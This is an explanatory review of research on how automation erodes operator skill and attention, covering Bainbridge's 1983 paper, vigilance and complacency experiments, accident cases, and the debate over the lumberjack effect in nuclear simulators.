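# Automation and the loss of human skill: how automated systems shift errors onto human operators

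## What automation leaves for people to do

Automation is the use of machines to carry out tasks, or parts of tasks, that people once did. It seldom removes people altogether. An airliner on autopilot still has pilots in the cockpit, and a chemical plant that regulates its own temperatures still has controllers at its displays. These pilots and controllers are *operators*, people responsible for a task that a machine partly or mostly performs. Drivers and doctors can be operators too. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have worried for more than forty years that a good machine leaves its operator little practice, even though the operator must still step in when it fails.

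The *degree of automation* is how much of a task a machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. A person does the rest. A phone that shows traffic jams only gathers information. If it also picks the route, it makes some of the decisions, and a car that steers itself along that route also carries them out.

As automation increases, people make different kinds of errors, and at different points in the work. A person who does a job by hand makes slips in doing it, while the operator of an automated system may set it up wrongly, overlook a fault or mishandle the return to manual control. Blame may also shift to the operator, who is usually the last person who could have prevented an accident, even one that began with a faulty machine or a poor design.

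### Bainbridge's argument

Most later work on the problem starts from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals and power, with some examples from aviation. She defined an irony as a set of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected".

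A designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to eliminate them from the system, but Bainbridge held that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble. She had no figures to offer because, she wrote, people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were hard to interpret. The designer also automates only what he or she can work out how to automate, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often with little support for doing them.

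In an automated plant, people are left to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, call a more experienced colleague or take over. A *takeover* is the moment when a person must resume control from a machine, as when cruise control cuts out on a hill and the driver has to find the accelerator again.

Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cited studies of process operators moving a plant from one steady level to another, published in a 1974 collection edited by Edwards and Lees. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to its new value, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. The experienced operators knew how large an adjustment to make and when, and Bainbridge wrote that these refinements are especially prone to decay when a skill goes unused. A once-experienced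 operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced again. Such an operator has to act and wait to see what happens, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction earlier. Something is probably already wrong with the process when the operator takes over, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

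*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A mild example is someone who could once find their way around unfamiliar cities with a paper map but no longer can after ten years of satellite navigation. Labour scholars, following Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), instead use the word for the redesign of a job so that it requires less skill, and Bainbridge also used it this way. Medical writing can mix the two meanings. For example, *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines deskilling as a fall in the skill a task requires, then applies the term to the erosion of doctors' own clinical reasoning.

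Operators also need to know how the process behaves so that they can work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and gave the example of a subject that a reader once passed an examination in and has not thought about since. She also thought that classroom teaching could not supply this knowledge, because operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. They understand and remember little of the theory they are taught without practical exercises. She reported some concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

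That generational worry is now called *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start. For example, a driver who has followed satellite navigation since the first lesson has never learned to read a map. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the distinction between deskilling and never-skilling to Berzin and Topol. *AI In Dental Education* separates them by career stage, with never-skilling a risk for trainees and deskilling a risk for experienced clinicians. The distinction matters for any remedy because a refresher course assumes that people once had the skill.

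Besides general knowledge, an operator in manual control has a mental picture of what the plant is doing, which Bainbridge called working storage. It consists less of raw readings than of predictions and decisions the operator has worked out and expects to need. Building it takes time, so manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must quickly take over from an automatic system has not had time to build this picture and so acts on very little information.

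Operators are said to be *out of the loop* when they lack current knowledge of a process because a machine has been controlling it. A passenger who has been reading is out of the loop when the driver suddenly asks for directions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, summarises later research in much the same terms as Bainbridge: higher levels of automation can leave people less able to understand the state of a system or to intervene. This differs from deskilling. Even an excellent driver can be out of the loop, and can recover by paying attention to the road for a few minutes, whereas lost skill takes longer to restore. The two are easy to confuse, and accident reports can often be read either way.

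One job left for the operator is to watch the automated system and call for help when needed. This takes *vigilance*, sustained attention to a source on which little happens. Citing work Norman Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention of this kind for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm with a sound signal must therefore monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system stops working. A *silent failure* is a machine fault that produces no alarm, or none the operator notices, such as a freezer that stops overnight without warning.

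Bainbridge wrote that operators do not effectively monitor a system that has worked acceptably for a long time, which makes such faults harder to catch. Researchers now use the term *complacency* for checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A household that never checks its bank statements because its automatic payments have always gone through is complacent if it could lose its house over a missed payment. Plant managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

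Bainbridge used the phrase "an impossible task" for checking an automatic system's decisions, which is harder than staying alert. The company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check that the system is doing the job well. The operator must know what correct behaviour looks like at each stage, which takes special training or displays. A computer that follows fully specified rules also works faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following the rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds a human should overrule it.

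This last step does not always hold. Many results are far easier to check than to produce, and a person who could not have computed the best route can still see that the car is heading for a river. Bainbridge leaves room for this by allowing that people can judge whether decisions are "acceptable". Her argument is strongest where a wrong answer looks much like a right one, or where the result shows only after it is too late to act.

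Later researchers have classified the errors more finely than she did. *Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own checking, and it can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as when a writer leaves "form" in a sentence that needed "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice despite contrary evidence, as when a writer accepts a "correction" to a colleague's surname while the colleague's signature is on the same screen. A *mode error* has a different cause. The operator acts as if the machine were in one operating state when it is in another, as when someone types a password without noticing that caps lock is on.

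### The remedies and the final irony

Several of Bainbridge's remedies concern the machine. Automatic systems, she wrote, "should fail obviously". A good controller tends to hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. She wanted such systems to monitor what they control for unusual movements and raise the alarm early. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so the crew or the automation has to stabilise it. Faults that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. She concluded that nobody should build a process if engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

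If operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them using methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. One popular way to keep operators attentive is to give them more to detect. Bainbridge warned against doing this by adding computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy for the loss of skill was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she added, they must have simulator practice instead. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic and expensive one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Written procedures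 can't cover unforeseen faults either, and she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

Some regulators require operators to practise regularly. Gan and Gan (2026) describe the American rules in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. A nuclear reactor operator keeps an active licence by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming. Every licence holder also takes an annual operating test. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. It is easy to count hours and landings, but harder to establish whether they preserve the particular skill an emergency requires.

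Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of experience on the job. Bainbridge concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She called this "perhaps the final irony." It is awkward to ask a company for this investment, because the better the system performs, the more the training looks like money spent preparing for something that never happens.

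### What was evidence in 1983

The paper is a short review that makes an argument and contains no new experiment. Some steps of the argument rest on studies. The contrast between smooth and oscillating control comes from comparisons of experienced and inexperienced operators, the half-hour limit comes from Mackworth's research, and the account of working storage comes from Bainbridge's earlier work on how operators think.

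"Ironies of Automation" cites no source for its claim that manual skills deteriorate without use, the step that later readers cite most often. The operator studies describe skilled performance, but they do not show that a skilled operator who stops practising goes back to performing like a novice, or how long that takes. Bainbridge supports her claim that knowledge fades by appealing to readers' memory of old examinations, and she reports the worry about the next generation of operators only as a concern. She also asserts, without supporting data, that operators stop monitoring a reliable system. The "impossible task" is a logical argument that can be accepted or rejected without data. To show how much skill matters to operators, she describes one plant she knew of, where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

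She also reported findings that favoured automation. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that overall control in a busier cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to fly at the same time. So even in 1983, the evidence did not show that automating part of a job always makes people worse at the rest.

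### Later assessments

Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing Bainbridge's paper by November 2016, according to *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017). Barry Strauch had worked for the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. He tested Bainbridge's ironies against accident reports, including some from investigations he had taken part in.

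The accident on the cruise ship *Crown Princess* most closely matches Bainbridge's warning that an operator who takes over may set the process into oscillation. The captain and staff captain had engaged an automated navigation system with settings that did not suit the sea, and the ship began to wander. They widened the permitted steering range to quieten the alarms, which made the wandering worse, and then handed over to the second mate. When the turns grew, he switched to manual steering, as operators learn to do, and set off a series of increasing swings that heeled the ship to 24 degrees and injured 298 people. He did not know what settings the others had chosen, and investigators criticised the crew's training on the navigation system. He was therefore out of the loop, but it is unclear whether his steering skill had also decayed through disuse.

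In Strauch's other early case, an autopilot masked a fault. A Boeing 747SP bound for San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft fell into a spiralling dive. The pilots recovered and landed. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor the flight instruments properly, a task Bainbridge had called humanly impossible to sustain. They also thought he could probably have avoided the dive by disengaging the autopilot and flying by hand as soon as the engine lost power.

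Strauch added further ironies. Automation can hide an operator's existing weaknesses. The captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight examinations, passing each on the second attempt, and usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. Designers also add more functions than operators can master in their training. In 2013 a Boeing 777 flying about 20 knots too slow struck the edge of the runway at San Francisco after its automatic throttle had entered a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. The pilots did not realise this, which was a mode error in the strict sense, and neither the airline's managers nor its instructors had known that the system could behave that way. The airline also discouraged flying by hand, so the crew lacked the practice Bainbridge recommended, but that does not explain why nobody had told them about the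 mode.

Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) also reviewed three fields that depend on technology, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, and found that the machines were faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They acknowledged that published cases cannot show how widespread a problem is, a limit that applies equally to Strauch. Unlike accidents, takeovers that go well usually produce no reports.

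High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, is an extreme form of the "impossible task". *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) examines this kind of trading. A person needs 150 to 200 milliseconds to react to a simple light or sound, while a trade can take about 10 microseconds, so a program could make some 15,000 trades before a person reacts. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before it stopped a faulty system. Baxter and Cartlidge found most convincing an analysis that the firm had put test software on the live market by mistake. The failure was silent because that software gave no information on profit or loss, and the traders could not have checked each trade however much they had practised.

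Generative AI, which produces text, images and program code on request, extends the operator's role to office work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes work shifting from producing content to evaluating and verifying it. It cites Ben Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the required oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that experts over-rely on AI too, especially just outside their own speciality, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar language. The agent makes it easy for the programmer to do work they never had the skill for, so this over-reliance does not come from a loss of skill.

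Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make a more basic complaint in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They note that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the "substitution principle", the common assumption that a new device has only its intended effects on the system around it. They argue that this assumption fails wherever the parts of a system interact, and that the human variability designers try to suppress also makes up for gaps in the design. If so, a count of operator errors understates what operators contribute, because it omits the trouble they prevented.

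Strauch's own paper contains the strongest evidence against a pessimistic view of automation. Around 1983, the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. When Strauch wrote, automation had spread through nearly the whole fleet, yet the country's two most recent fatal airline accidents were a turboprop crash in 2009 and the San Francisco crash of 2013. Accidents had also become rarer at refineries and nuclear plants. Strauch credited better hardware, procedures, oversight and training, among other things, so the decline does not isolate the effect of automation. But it does rule out any simple claim that more automation has meant more accidents.

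### Remaining errors and total errors

Operators can get worse at catching a machine's failures while the whole system gets safer. Suppose people doing a task by hand make errors in 10 of every 1,000 cases, and a machine that replaces them fails in 1 of every 1,000. An operator who has kept in practice catches 90% of those failures, leaving 0.1 errors per 1,000 cases, while one who has fallen out of practice catches 50%, leaving 0.5. The loss of skill multiplies the remaining errors by five, but the total is still one-twentieth of what it was when people did the task by hand.

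The general rule, if all errors are equally severe, is to compare two quantities:

machine failure rate × operator's miss rate, against the manual error rate.

The miss rate cannot exceed 1, so if the machine fails less often than people err, automation reduces total errors even when the operator catches none of the machine's failures. In the example, that would leave 1 error per 1,000, a tenth of the manual figure. Under these assumptions, deskilling can shrink the benefit of automation but never reverse it. If a particular automated system has made things worse overall, at least one of the assumptions must be false in that case.

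The most obvious assumption to question is that all errors are equally severe. A slip in manual work is often small and soon corrected, whereas a fault that both the machine and its operator miss may have grown for some time. With the unpractised operator in the example, the remaining errors would have to be 20 times as harmful on average as the manual ones to cancel the gain from automation. A difference that large is unlikely with a spreadsheet but may be plausible with an aircraft.

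Operators can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If the operator in the example overrode the machine in 1% of the cases it had handled correctly, and every override caused an error, that would add about 10 errors per 1,000 cases and cancel the gain. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* therefore sets out a fuller comparison for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It includes the misses and false alarms of each, the likelihood of a failure, and the value of right and wrong decisions.

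Finally, the machine may be unavailable, so that people have to do the whole job with whatever skill they have left. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for when its staff work alongside an automated checker. In their numerical illustration, the organisation detects 99.3% of errors while the best checker is working, compared with 86.8% for the weakest. With the best checker, the organisation pays for no routine practice, and its staff detect 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest checker. The managers in the model foresee this loss of skill and accept it, because practice costs money and adds little while the checker works.

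These figures come from a model, not from measurements, but they allow a rough estimate. Even if detection stayed at its worst level throughout every interruption, the organisation with the better checker would miss fewer errors overall unless interruptions took up more than about 19% of the time. Retraining would raise that threshold. An organisation that cares about its average should buy the better checker. One that cannot tolerate a single bad week needs to keep its operators in practice, even though the practice will look wasteful in every other week. To decide how much practice to provide, it needs a measured figure for how many errors its operators would miss during an interruption.

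## Experiments on watching a reliable machine

During the Second World War, psychologists began to measure how much people miss on a long watch, when the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth built the clock test, a simple imitation of a radar operator's work. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step each second, and about a dozen times every half-hour it jumped two steps at once. Over a two-hour session, the person watching had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump.

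People caught most of the double jumps at first. Accuracy then fell by about 10% over the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Other laboratories found a similar decline from different starting points. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three curves from tests with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to a little over 50% in the other two.

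Mackworth reduced or removed the decline with a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on how the person was doing. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Even very short breaks can help. In 1958 Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, and their detection rate fell much less than that of people who watched without a pause.

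It is less clear what goes wrong during a watch. From the early 1960s psychologists applied signal detection theory, which treats watching as a series of decisions on uncertain evidence. A person's *sensitivity* is how well they can tell a signal from the background, and their *criterion* is how much evidence they want before they report one. Sensitivity, written d′, comes from two rates that an experimenter can count:

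d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose someone starts a watch by catching 85% of signals and raising a false alarm on 5% of non-signals, which gives a d′ of about 2.7. An hour later they catch only 75%. If their false alarm rate has also fallen, to about 2%, d′ is still about 2.7 and they have become more reluctant to report anything. If their false alarm rate is still 5%, d′ has dropped to about 2.3 and they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

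In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detections to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Researchers still disagree, partly because many people in these tests raise hardly any false alarms. When someone raises one or two in a thousand, a single extra one changes d′, the estimate of sensitivity, by about 0.2. Jerison and Pickett suggested a simpler explanation, also in 1963, that people stop attending to the display for a while. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

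### When the machine does the watching

Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from Mackworth's clock test, which involved no automation. The person watched the dial alone and had nothing else to do. Operators of automated systems are usually busy with other work, and the machine catches most faults without their help.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, recreated that situation with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. Over four 30-minute sessions, participants kept a moving target centred and managed the aircraft's fuel, both by hand, while monitoring an automatic routine that checked the engine gauges for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

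The experimenters varied how many malfunctions the routine caught. At its high setting it dealt with 14 of every 16 (87.5%), and at its low setting 9 of every 16 (about 56%). The setting stayed the same for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose machine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose machine varied in reliability. On average they caught about 33% of the failures, against 82% for the other group. Parasuraman and colleagues called the result the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced complacency affects performance. In a second experiment, they removed the tracking and fuel tasks so that participants only had to watch the gauges. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the machine's reliability varied.

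The second experiment changes the meaning of the first because it shows that people had no trouble seeing the failures and could keep watching for half an hour. They missed the failures when they had other things to do and a machine seemed to be handling the gauges. Mackworth's breaks and telephone calls may do little to fix this problem of dividing attention.

The experiment compared machines of constant reliability with machines whose reliability changed, and the constant machines included bad ones. It therefore doesn't show that people watch a bad machine better than a good one, though it is often retold as proof of that. There are other reasons to think people watch better when failures are frequent. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the proportion of trials that contained a signal from 2% to 36%, and people reported more of the signals when signals were common. They also raised more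 false alarms, which is consistent with people needing less evidence to report something they expect. Operators of a machine that fails often also learn what a failure looks like and regularly practice responding. When a machine almost never fails, its operators don't get that practice, and the time they spend checking is nearly always wasted.

If the constant machine in the 1993 experiment failed on 12.5% of malfunctions at its high setting and its operator missed 67% of those, about 8 malfunctions in every 100 got past both of them. The changing machine failed on about 28% on average, but its operator missed only 18% of those, so about 5 in 100 got through. The less reliable machine gave the better joint result only because both machines failed so often. It doesn't follow that a company should buy the worse machine. A machine that fails once in 1,000 malfunctions lets at most one through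 even if its operator catches nothing. To match that, the changing machine's operator would have to catch more than 99% of its failures.

A better idea is to keep the reliable machine and change the operator's job from time to time. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short spell of manual work in each shift, though she proposed it to preserve skill. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice in monitoring does not overcome complacency, which affects both experts and novices.

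### Missing a fault and failing to look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments of this kind had not shown complacency. The experimenters had counted missed failures, not how often people checked, and a person can miss a failure while checking as often as they should.

Suppose a gauge shows a fault for 10 seconds before it resets. An operator with two other tasks might do best overall by checking the gauge once every 30 seconds, because checking more often would hurt performance on the other tasks too much. That operator will catch about a third of the faults. The numbers in this example are invented, but the result is close to the detection rate in the 1993 experiment. More generally, if a fault is visible for *T* seconds and the operator looks every *s* seconds, with *s* longer than *T*, the chance of catching it is *T/s*. A low detection rate is therefore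 not enough to show that the operator was complacent; one also has to show that *s* was longer than it should have been.

This standard is hard to meet because the experimenter needs both a record of where people looked and a calculation of where an ideal observer would have looked, given how often each source changes and how serious a miss would be. A classic version of that calculation comes from communications engineering, where fully capturing a signal that varies up to *W* times a second takes at least 2*W* samples a second. Real observers follow such rules only roughly. They look more at whatever is prominent or easy to look at, so a gauge at the edge of a panel may get too few looks for reasons unrelated to trust in a machine.

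In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman used eye tracking to record where experienced air traffic controllers looked while working with an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. Controllers who missed a conflict after the aid failed to report it had looked less at the radar display. This is better evidence than a count of misses because it links misses to how much controllers looked at the display, but it does not establish how much they should have looked.

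In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a simulated life-support system that hid each reading until the participant opened it. The experimenters could list exactly which readings a participant needed to verify the computer's diagnosis of a fault, and could log which ones the participant opened. Participants opened fewer than they needed, though those who had seen the computer fail during training opened more than the others. The shortfall is hard to dispute because it is measured against a list of necessary readings instead of an ideal rate of checking.

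*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies an ideal-observer calculation to earlier data from a multi-task flight simulation. The model rates how efficient each way of dividing attention among the tasks is. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People using automation with constant, high reliability divided their attention less efficiently than the best strategy would have, which supports the original finding. But their strategy became more efficient over time. If growing trust in the machine had made them complacent, it should have become less efficient. Their poor detection may instead have come from being slow to work out how to divide their attention.

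There is good evidence that people sometimes check automated systems less than they need to. There is less reason to think that this explains every missed failure in the older experiments, or that people necessarily get worse the longer they work with a reliable machine. After an accident, an investigator who finds that an operator overlooked a fault has established an omission error. Before calling the operator complacent, the investigator would also have to say how often a sensible person would have checked.

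### More automation and harder falls

The machine in the 1993 study had one job, watching gauges, and only its reliability changed. A designer also has to choose the degree of automation. According to a widely used rule of thumb, each increase improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. Christopher Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

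In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base the claim mainly on a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that Linda Onnasch led and published with Wickens and others in 2014. It covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Onnasch's team looked at performance in routine conditions and after the automation failed, at workload, and at *situation awareness*, roughly the operator's up-to-date knowledge of what the system is doing and is about to do.

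Few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, and ranked them again by how well people did, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then measured how far the two rankings agreed, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. In the simplest case, with no ties, it is

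τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher score, and −1 means that every increase went with a lower one. The averages came out as the lumberjack effect predicts:

| As the degree of automation rises | Average τ | Experiments with data |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
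| Perceived workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

The evidence is strongest for the benefit in routine work. The result for breakdowns comes from half as many experiments, and some of those found no effect. The effect on workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The averages also combine conflicting results. Workload rose strongly with automation in two experiments and fell strongly in six. Situation awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, rose in two and did not change in four.

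The measure of situation awareness also has a weakness, because it included omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, alongside people's answers to questions about the system. This makes it harder to explain mistakes by lost awareness, since in some of the experiments the mistakes were the evidence for it.

Onnasch's team also looked for a point at which the trade-off gets worse, and thought they had found one between machines that analyse information and machines that choose what to do. A monitor that shows a patient's blood pressure falling leaves the doctor to decide on a treatment, while a machine that recommends the drug takes over part of that decision. Among the six experiments that crossed this point, the average for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the average for breakdowns fell to −0.90. Their explanation was that people who choose their own actions keep a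 better grasp of the situation.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for −0.90 is weak. The figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both from the same research group in Berlin, because the others did not test a return to manual work. A designer could reasonably treat the boundary as a warning, but would be mistaken to treat it as a fixed rule.

Rankings also do not measure how much worse people get. A tau of −0.34 could come from operators who respond one second later or from operators who crash the aircraft. Comparing the machine's failure rate with the operator's miss rate requires the miss rate, which the meta-analysis does not give.

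### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had spent years studying automation in simulated nuclear control rooms, and the lumberjack effect did not match what they had seen there. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and one of those four had used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. They accepted that the effect might describe simple laboratory tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they saw little evidence that it described complex work.

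Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) base their own evidence in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* on a reanalysis of four experiments run between 1998 and 2009. In the 2009 experiment, an automatic system brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, while operators unfamiliar with this much automation helped when something failed. The researchers searched the performance data, video, logs and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop, and plant experts then examined the 17 more closely. The researchers concluded that the loss of performance they had expected was absent.

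The 1998 experiment raised a different problem, which was how to measure the degree of automation. Plant experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how much automation each involved. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the sorting from the plant's records by counting the controllers, protection systems and automatic programs at work and how long each ran, but they could produce almost any order by changing the formula. An experimenter sets the degree of automation in a laboratory, but in a power station hundreds of automatic devices start and stop as conditions change, and it may not be possible to say that one hour of work was more automated than another.

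The other two experiments, both from 2002, tested computerised procedures. A nuclear crew works through long written procedures, and a computer can display the steps, check the plant's state or carry out some of the steps. In the first experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance during failures. Jamieson and Skraaning list the participants as licensed operators in their summary table, but elsewhere in the same slides they say that most participants were engineers and that participants worked alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about professional crews.

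Most of the debate concerns the second experiment. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant, with manual procedures and three degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that situation awareness rose as automation increased. They found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

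Wickens and colleagues replied that this had not been a proper test. Their most serious objection was that the computer had kept working. The crews were using it to test the plant's pressure relief system, and the fault was a valve that would not close. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad guidance, and a working computer could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve.

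Jamieson and Skraaning's tables give this objection some support. In 2018 they listed the crews' performance as a routine result and left blank the column for a return to manual work. In the 2020 article they presented performance as a response to failure and said they had no measure of routine work. The experiment took place years before anyone intended it as a test of the lumberjack effect, and it matches such a test only loosely.

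Their answer, developed in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), is reasonable, though. They argue that researchers have no agreed definition of automation failure, and that a narrow one leaves out much of what happens in real accidents. An automatic system may do exactly what its designers intended with a false reading from a broken sensor and still leave its operators with a serious problem. But this argument broadens the question more than it defends the 2002 experiment, in which the computer was not misled either.

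Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what they need to know when taking over. Asking at the end also gives operators time to work out what happened. The reported rise in awareness may therefore be a real rise in a less useful kind of knowledge.

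The study also had only eight crews. With that number, an ordinary comparison of two conditions has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would be large enough to matter in a control room. The lack of a significant effect on failure performance is therefore weak evidence that there was none. The small sample cannot explain away the result for situation awareness, because an effect did appear there, in the opposite direction to the one the lumberjack effect predicts.

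With more automation, however, the operators gave worse ratings to their cooperation with the computer and reported more trouble with being out of the loop. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning marked the out-of-the-loop ratings as support for the lumberjack effect, but they gave them little weight in the article because measured performance had not changed. The change in these ratings was statistically stronger than the rise in situation awareness, which only just reached the usual threshold for significance. People can misjudge their own performance, but experienced operators may also notice a loss of spare capacity before their performance suffers.

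So the nuclear experiments do not refute the lumberjack effect, but they show how little it had been tested on professionals. A control-room designer who used the 2014 meta-analysis would be relying mostly on results from students. Of its four experiments with non-students, only Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers measured a return to manual work. That study was counted as showing no effect, although the controllers tended to do worse with the unreliable aid than without it.

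### Where the spare attention goes

Professional operators know the system behind the display, and this may be a more important difference between the laboratory experiments and the nuclear ones than experience itself. A student can press the key when a gauge goes red, but an operator may have noticed ten minutes earlier that two other readings did not fit together. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in experts too. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has run three large experiments on how to use novices to study control-room work, so it evidently thinks the step from novices to experts needs its own research.

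A crew probably misses fewer faults than a person working alone, but the benefit is smaller than it would be if crew members erred independently. If three people each had an even chance of missing a fault, and did so independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But errors are unlikely to be independent when colleagues read the same screen and trust the same computer, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

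Competing work may explain more of the disagreement. Automation frees some of the operator's attention, and the effect depends on where that attention goes. In the 1993 experiment, people missed failures when they also had to handle tracking and fuel, but caught nearly all of them when they had nothing else to do. The nuclear crews had no unrelated task to distract them from their procedure, and their awareness went up, if the measure can be trusted.

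Research on driving fits this account. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews studies of cars that control only their speed and distance from the car ahead, and of cars that also steer. With either system, drivers who took up other activities were less aware of the road than drivers in manual control. Drivers asked to watch for objects around them could be more aware than in manual driving, because they no longer had to put effort into the controls. The system that also steered gave drivers more opportunity to do either.

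Onnasch's team found no difference between experiments with one task and experiments with several, but they had only four single-task experiments to compare. More than a decade later, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, still described the findings on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road, for example, and others had not. Drivers choose what to do with their spare attention, so telling them to watch the road during an experiment removes some of the inattention being studied.

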